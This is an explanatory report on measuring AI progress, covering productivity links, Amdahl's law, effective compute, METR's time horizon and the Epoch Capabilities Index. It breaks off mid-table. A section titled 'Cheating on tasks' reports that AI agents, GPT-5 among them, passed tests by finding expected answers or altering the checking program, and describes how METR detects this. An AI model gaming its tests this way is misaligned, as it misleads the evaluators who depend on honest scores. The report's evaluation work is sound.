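# Measuring AI progress by capability and by productivity

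## What counts as AI progress, and what an intelligence explosion would be

The two main measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are task capability and productivity. Task capability is what an AI system can do on defined tasks under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Productivity is output per unit of input, such as the work a person finishes in an hour. As of 2026, test scores have risen very fast, while the effects on firms and national economies are smaller and harder to find. This gap is relevant to whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, and whether the published numbers would show it if it had.

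A software firm might have ten programmers and release four new versions of its product a year. A new AI model then solves 90% of the problems on a standard coding test, up from 50% for last year's model, so task capability has risen. The programmers write code faster with the new model, but every release still waits for a security review, customer trials and a decision about which features to build. The firm again ships four versions that year with ten people, so its productivity, measured by releases, has not changed.

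### From a test score to economic value

Several links join the test score to the economic result, and any of them can fail while the earlier ones hold:

- Capability: the model solves the problem in a test.
- Adoption: people at work use the model for problems of that kind.
- Time saved: they finish sooner than they would have without it, counting the time they spend on instructions and checking.
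- Output: the hours they save turn into more finished work.
- Value: somebody wants the extra work and will pay for it.

Losses at each link multiply. Suppose half of the firm's programmers use the model, coding takes a third of their hours, and the model cuts that coding time by 40%. The firm then saves just under 7% of its programming hours (1/2 × 1/3 × 40%). If only half of the saved hours go into work that reaches customers, a model that nearly doubled its test score raises output by about 3%.

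Adoption is the easiest link to document. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite a survey in which 47% of developers reported using AI tools every day, and a company statement that AI generates half of the new code at Google. They are much less sure how directly the rapid improvement in scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, becomes productivity once people have to fit the tools into real work. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives one reason, which is that benchmarks are clean and contained while real work is messy and open-ended. She regards observed productivity as the ultimate real-world measure.

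Productivity is also hard to measure. Lawyers and product managers don't produce standard units of output, and The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 2* notes that knowledge work has no single accepted productivity metric. Many firms count activity, such as emails or processed tickets, and 60% of executives in a Deloitte survey used such indicators to measure productivity. Lines of code are a poor measure too, since a programmer with an AI model can produce many more of them without producing a better program.

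### Leading and lagging measures

A measure can move before the change people want to know about (a leading indicator) or after it (a lagging indicator). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classes benchmarks as leading indicators of automated AI research, because capabilities come before adoption. It classes information about how AI companies use AI in-house as lagging. Hiring and firing may lag further, since a company could sideline its human researchers some time before changing how many it employs.

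National statistics are among the last measures to reflect AI progress. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) deliberately uses them because they measure economic impact directly, while earlier signals are more speculative. In July 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of an economic transformation. That finding is informative about the economy up to about that date, but it is weak evidence about whether a change had begun inside an AI laboratory a few weeks earlier.

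A leading measure gives an earlier signal, but it needs an extra assumption to connect it with what people care about, and that assumption may be wrong. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field's growth, argues that forecasts that extend trend lines have this problem, because the trends rely heavily on what is easy to measure, and how close AI is to doing AI research is hard to measure. Publication delays can also turn a leading measure into a late one. Companies usually announce benchmark scores when they release a model, which they may have used internally for months. Cotra suggests that they publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

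### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Many quantities in AI grow by a roughly constant multiple each year. People commonly express such growth as a yearly multiple, a doubling time, or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, its doubling time in years is log 2 ÷ log *g*. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

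| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

On an ordinary chart, each of these makes a curve that gets steeper and steeper, which people easily mistake for acceleration. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, then appears as a straight line. At 5× a year, training computation grows about 3,000-fold in five years, but the rate is the same in the last year as in the first. Acceleration means the doubling time gets shorter, which appears on a logarithmic chart as an upward bend.

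Growth can also slow down and still be exponential. Computing power in newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, so on a logarithmic chart its line bends downward but still climbs steeply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a trend that bends upward. The length of task AI models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which raises its yearly growth from 3.3-fold to about 8-fold.

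A single increase in the rate of AI progress is not by itself an intelligence explosion. A new technique can raise the rate once, after which it stays constant at the higher level.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a job takes ten days, of which five go on writing code and five on everything else. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the job still takes five days, so the whole job goes only twice as fast. If AI makes nine of the ten days' work instantaneous, one day remains and the job goes ten times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the speed-up of the whole is

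1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job, if AI is 10× faster at its share | Whole job, if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |

The last few per cent of a job to be automated can greatly affect its speed. Automating the first half doubles the speed, and going from 90% to 99% can multiply it by ten. The share of work automated is therefore a poor guide to speed unless we know what the rest consists of. If writing code takes 40% of engineers' time and AI writes 80% of the code instantaneously, the engineers are at most about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic ran into this effect when its staff merged more AI-written code and human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

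In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2026) identifies three quantities as decisive for research in any field: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows what share of the work must stay human. According to *AI's most important number has never been measured*, the published estimates come from studies of how people currently spend their time, and none of them measures the minimum human work required. The speed-up could also differ from the formula's result because the work itself can change. Researchers may drop the kinds of project that AI cannot help with and put their effort where it can, which would make the speed-up larger. Or they may find that further progress keeps requiring new contributions that AI cannot yet make, which would make it smaller.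 Economists model such substitutions with production functions, which this report discusses later with Anthropic's internal measures.

### Effective compute and software progress

AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, or compute, and partly because better algorithms, data and training methods get more out of each unit of compute. The second kind of improvement is called software progress. Researchers usually express it as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If training a model this year takes half the compute that an equally good model took last year, software has improved twofold.

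Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, puts both parts on one scale. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, gives the example of a later model that uses twice the compute, with algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, so its effective compute is four times as large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates yearly growth at about 5× for training compute in the most compute-intensive models and roughly 2× to 6× for algorithmic efficiency, which implies that effective compute grows 10× to 30× a year.

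The software factor in that product is very uncertain. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) collects estimates for the main training stage, with error bars running from 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess for all training is about 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Companies often do not disclose how much compute they used, and it is hard to decide when two very different models perform equally well. For that comparison, METR's survey had to rely on an imagined panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value.

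Ho also doubts that the estimates isolate new ideas. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and at 10× a year the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not that different. Better training data may explain much of the gain, and scale may explain more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. An old invention can therefore yield new "software progress" simply because companies spend more on training. The paper attributes 88% of the gains it extrapolates, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit grows with scale, although it extrapolates to training runs about 100,000 times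 larger than those in its experiments.

This result makes an explosion harder to detect. A sustained jump in compute efficiency is one of the signs Chan and colleagues would expect if AI were speeding up research, but the same jump could come from larger training budgets. The jump would be much stronger evidence if training compute had stayed flat.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of "the baby Newton and better". People could educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine, at which point there would be "an explosive development in science". The better-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good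 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

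As the term is now used, an intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves the AI that does the research. The AI at the start can be less capable than the machine Good described, since it needs to be good at AI research but need not surpass people at everything. Good's argument also leaves open how long a machine will take to design a better machine. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress may slow down even with machines doing all the work. The later discussion of when faster progress becomes an explosion gives the exact condition.

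People often mistake weaker claims for claims of an intelligence explosion. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output, as if the person worked that much faster. The pace of AI progress is how fast the capability of a developer's best models rises, relative to a stated earlier period. A fourfold uplift does not necessarily quadruple the pace, because experiments still have to wait for chips. The pace can also increase for other reasons, such as more funding. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of the increase caused by AI's own contribution to research. Even this acceleration could happen once and stop, so it is not enough to show an intelligence explosion.

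The early stage of an intelligence explosion is hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth. Suppose capability, on some scale, doubles every eight months. In a second case, the first doubling also takes eight months, but each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before, so the second takes six months and the third four and a half. After 14 months, capability has grown 3.4-fold in the steady case and fourfold in the accelerating case, a difference most measures would be too imprecise to detect. After about 30 months, it has grown about 14-fold in the steady case and about a thousandfold in the accelerating case. Some limit would eventually interrupt the accelerating growth, but much of that growth could happen before a slow measure showed the acceleration.

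### Rapid economic expansion

Rapid economic expansion is economy-wide growth many times faster than historical rates, driven by machines that replace labour and build more machines. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, for example, estimates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double about every year, whereas today's output takes a few decades to double. An intelligence explosion might cause rapid economic expansion, but the two are separate events, and either could appear in the data without the other.

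An intelligence explosion could happen before its effects are visible outside AI companies. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside these companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate elsewhere. Systems that excel at AI research might also need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before they are useful in a factory or a hospital. Anthropic likewise expects that recursive self-improvement alone would not immediately change industrial production, because drug trials, elections and many other processes would still take time.

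In the reverse case, the economy grows very fast because AI does ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for this case on the grounds that automating ordinary work would be worth more than automating research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development, and the article attributes only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988 to research spending, though it concedes that the data may understate what research contributes. If the argument is right, measured economic growth could accelerate sharply while AI itself kept improving at a steady exponential rate.

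Forecasters disagree sharply about how much an acceleration in AI progress would change society. In METR's survey, eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on general forecasting questions, gave 8%. The groups were much further apart on extreme events in society, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every such event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, and assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The percentages deserve little weight because there were only 18 participants, but the disagreement is about what would follow from an acceleration, which no measure of AI capability can settle.

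New evidence may not settle the earlier dispute either. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect an explosion can attribute contrary evidence to a temporary bottleneck, while people who expect a plateau can attribute it to the automation of unusually easy tasks. Deciding beforehand what a result would mean gives some protection against this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a similar problem for companies that track automation in their own laboratories, which also need to know what value of a metric indicates excessive risk. We therefore ask of each measure below what value it would show if an intelligence explosion had begun, and how soon.

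## Task length as a measure of capability: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of completing the task. Scores on different benchmarks have no common unit, so a model's scores of 60% on one test and 30% on another do not show how much work it could take over. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) describes human time as a common unit for comparing very different kinds of task.

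### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current estimates and explains the method. Most of the tasks are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear criterion of success that a program can check. The measurement has five steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task.
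2. METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Staff choose and adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks.
3. The resulting AI agent attempts every task in the main set six times, within limits on running time and on the amount of text it can process.
4. A program scores each attempt, and METR's staff look for cheating.
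5. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. If *t* is the time a human expert needs for a task, *H* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* is a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the predicted probability of success is

*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*b*</sup>).

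When *t* equals *H*, the fraction is 1 and the probability is one half. Because the formula uses the ratio of *t* to *H*, lengthening a task from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and *b* is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration. The model succeeds at about 87% of half-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 33% of 40-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which the same curve gives as *H* ÷ 4<sup>1/*b*</sup>. For this model, it is about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more informative for anyone who needs dependable results. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

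### What a 12-hour horizon means

In a 12-hour horizon, the 12 hours are the time a person would need for a task, which is used to measure how difficult the task is. They are not the time a model can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times as fast as people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours.

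An agent can run for days without having a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the agent therefore helps with only some of its failures.

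The people METR times are also new to each task. A programmer who has worked on a system for years might fix a problem in 20 minutes that would take a contractor two hours. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople posting the chart of rising horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score.

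### From the 2025 result to Time Horizon 1.1

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought growth might have sped up in 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use. If the results carried over to real software work, the trend implied that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

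In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates with a larger set of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
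| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 (confidence interval) | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models but kept its old estimates for the earliest models, so the doubling time since 2019 does not independently confirm the original result. From 2023 on, the doubling time is a fifth shorter than under the old estimates. The new estimates were lower for older models and higher for recent ones. Those for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but found that this explained a relatively small share of the differences.

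The larger suite has many more long tasks, but METR measured human times for only five of the 31. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The horizons of the strongest models depend most on these long tasks.

### Calculating a doubling time from two models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 32 months later. Their horizons in Time Horizon 1.1 are 3.5 minutes and 320 minutes, a ratio of about 91. Since log<sub>2</sub> 91 is about 6.5, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times in 32 months, or once every 4.9 months (about 150 days).

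METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for the period by fitting a line through the leading models released since 2023, rather than using only the first and last. When an estimate uses only two models, an error in either one's horizon has a larger effect the closer together they were released, as the next Claude model illustrates.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the time horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's current figure for Opus 4.5, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, is 4.9 hours. An increase from 4.9 to 12 hours over that period implies a doubling time of about two months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be 22 months, and if it were 66 hours, it would be 20 days.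 These calculations also ignore any uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 figure. Estimates for two successive models are therefore too uncertain to show whether progress has accelerated.

### Models that outran the tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved most of the tasks METR could give it. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve falls to 50% success, so estimating it precisely requires enough tasks that the model fails. Cotra counts 19 software tasks of more than eight hours in the data for Opus 4.6. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. If a model solves nearly everything, the horizon depends on a few of the longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them.

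| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

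When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

A month after the warning, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on its capabilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several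 weeks. Other evidence could therefore still limit the estimate of a model's capabilities when its time horizon was too long to measure.

Measuring longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people do each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of developing the tasks. If the leading time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow from 16 to 32 hours in the time it takes to recruit people and run such a study.

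### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a broader evaluation of public models on skills that matter for AI research and development. It kept the time horizon and added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. It also introduced an index called MCI, with its own modelling method.

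Growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier measurements, since a doubling time of 3.6 months from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025 gives about 34 hours in September 2026. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, which she considered too low by March.

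The models did much worse at tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than humans.

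One likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can easily check thousands of attempts. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, so such decisions produce far fewer usable rewards. AI research requires both checkable work and these harder-to-judge decisions, so a working-week horizon on checkable tasks does not mean that a model can do a researcher's week of work.

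The same difference makes further measurement harder. A program can score thousands of attempts at a coding task, but only an expert can decide whether a proposed evaluation is useful, and experts may disagree. As models improve at checkable work, more of the tasks that people still do better need expert judges. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's more creative evaluations but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

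### Clean tasks and messy work

Critics object that tasks with automatic scoring leave out what makes real work difficult. A program that runs correctly may pass the test even though colleagues would reject it as unreadable, undocumented or incompatible with the rest of the system. Companies also train their models heavily on problems that can be scored automatically, so the horizon may measure the kind of work on which AI improves fastest.

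Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he extrapolates from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, his extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

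Naam estimated the 26.7 hours by converting the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into time horizons. METR did not measure it, and some of the gap may come from the conversion. Employees may also give an AI requests that nobody could complete, which would lower the internal success rate. But a difference of more than a hundredfold is too large to dismiss on these grounds alone.

METR largely accepts the objection about the level of the horizon. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The remaining dispute is about the trend. If messy work lags behind clean work by a constant factor, its horizon doubles at the same rate and reaches any given length later. With a doubling time of four months, a hundredfold gap would take a little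 over two years to close. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the slower growth continues, forecasts based on the time horizon will date the automation of real research too early.

### Software and other fields

METR measures the time horizon mainly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. These fields suit the method because success is easy to define and an agent can test its own work, but AI companies also put disproportionate effort into coding. Ord points out that the time a task takes people cannot fully explain how hard it is for AI. Some spatial reasoning tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, and AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

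To test whether the trend appears elsewhere, METR analyzed nine benchmarks in fields including scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. It found rates of improvement generally similar to the original seven-month doubling. The horizons differed widely between fields, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The software horizon is therefore poor evidence of how long a task AI can do in law or medicine. It is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, because much AI research consists of programming and machine learning. However, the November results show that the software horizon doesn't capture important parts of that work either.

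### Wide intervals and the choice of tasks

*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the confidence intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) was obviously more capable than GPT-4 (March 2023), but their intervals overlap substantially. METR has responded by adding tasks. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate in the original suite to 2.3 times in Time Horizon 1.1, but METR still considers the interval very wide.

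When two models' intervals overlap, their order can look less certain than it is. METR calculates the intervals by estimating how much a model's horizon would change with a different sample of tasks. An unusually hard sample would lower the estimates for both models, so their order could be fairly certain even when each horizon is not. Testing both models on the same tasks helps less in ranking them at the top of the range, where both may solve nearly all the tasks.

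METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, because its analysis treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the intervals became 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because averaging only the successful times makes a task look shorter than it is. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks would look too short compared with the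 others, which could change the doubling time.

The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend, as the change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days shows. METR thinks its new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and acknowledges that it changed the suite without rigid selection criteria. It now thinks it is important to define which population of tasks the suite should represent. Until it does, there is no single correct doubling time for a better experiment to find.

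Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with the scale. They used 26 AI models' results to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty rose almost steadily over most of the range but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute tasks, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

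This could explain part of the apparent acceleration since 2023. The leading models crossed the flat part of the scale between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour. Steady improvement in ability would have made the horizon grow unusually fast during those two years. It would not explain the fast growth since then, from an hour to about a working week. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* raises the possibility that the faster trend reflects the companies' focus on coding, and compares the trend with Epoch AI's broader index. The next section covers the statistical test for acceleration in that index.

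### Cheating on tasks

An agent can pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answers or changing the program that checks its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. If METR counted these attempts as successes, it would overestimate the time horizon, and it would also overestimate the horizon's growth if newer models were better at cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI-assisted review of GPT-5's written reasoning that found many cases of cheating.

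METR searches each set of attempts for cheating, using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to change the score. METR also removes or repairs tasks that are easy to exploit. These checks reduce the error but depend on recognising the cheating. There is also no fully neutral way to score cheating, because counting it as failure may understate what the model could have done honestly. Only 31 tasks are eight hours or longer, so how METR scores a few attempts could noticeably change a leading model's horizon.

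### What the time horizon would show in an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time of the time horizon should keep getting shorter. A hyperbolic curve has this property and goes to infinity at a definite date. METR fitted curves to the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential matched the data much better than a hyperbolic curve or a straight line.

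The later figures suggest that progress sped up once. The doubling time was about seven months over the whole period from 2019, 89 days for models since 2024 in Time Horizon 1.1, and about 3.6 months (110 days) in the reports on the November update. Because the tasks and periods differ, the rise from 89 to 110 days does not show a slowdown, but it also does not suggest that the doubling time is still falling.

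The measure could miss the beginning of an explosion. Suppose the doubling time fell suddenly from 110 to 55 days. After six months, the horizon would have grown about tenfold instead of threefold, making it roughly three times as long as the old trend predicted. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview spans a factor of more than six, so one model with such a horizon would not be convincing evidence of the change. METR would need several models and enough long tasks to test them.

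The public chart would also show the change late. METR publishes a horizon only once the model is public, and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR skipped some important releases because it lacked capacity. For its separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to internal evidence that the public chart lacks.

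The horizon could also rise towards infinity without an intelligence explosion. If a future model completed 90% of tasks at every length, the fitted curve would never fall to 50%, so the model would have no finite 50% horizon. A modest improvement in how a model recovers from mistakes could bring it to that point, even if AI research continued at its previous speed. A very long horizon would show that task length no longer limits the model on this kind of work, but researchers would need a different measure to tell whether AI progress was accelerating.

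## Many benchmarks on one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It can cover more kinds of work than METR's tasks, which are mostly software-based and became too easy to measure the best models. Its makers can also keep adding harder tests. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and recalculates it as new results come in.

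### Why single benchmarks saturate

A benchmark separates two models only if at least one of them gets some questions right and some wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the index, gives an example from each end of the range. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score zero on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years and some within months, which is too short to show whether progress has sped up.

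A single benchmark can also make steady progress look uneven. Scores rise slowly while most questions are too hard, quickly in the middle of the range, and slowly again near 100%. To track progress for longer, researchers have to link an old benchmark to a newer, harder one, using models tested on both.

### The item response model

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

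expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

- *C* is the capability of the model, which is its ECI score.
- *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as *C*.
- *α* is the slope of the benchmark, also called its discrimination. It sets how quickly scores rise as models become more capable.

When *C* equals *D*, the exponent is zero, so the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

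Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, while benchmark B has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Model X has taken only A and scored 73%. Model Y has taken only B and scored 27%. Turning the formula round gives each model's capability:

*C* = *D* + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ *α*.

For model X, the logarithm is about 1, so its capability is 130 + 1/0.1 = 140. For model Y, the logarithm is about −1, so its capability is 150 − 1/0.2 = 145. Model Y is more capable despite its much lower score. The formula also predicts how each model would score on the test it has not taken.

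| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% (measured) | 12% (predicted) | 140 |
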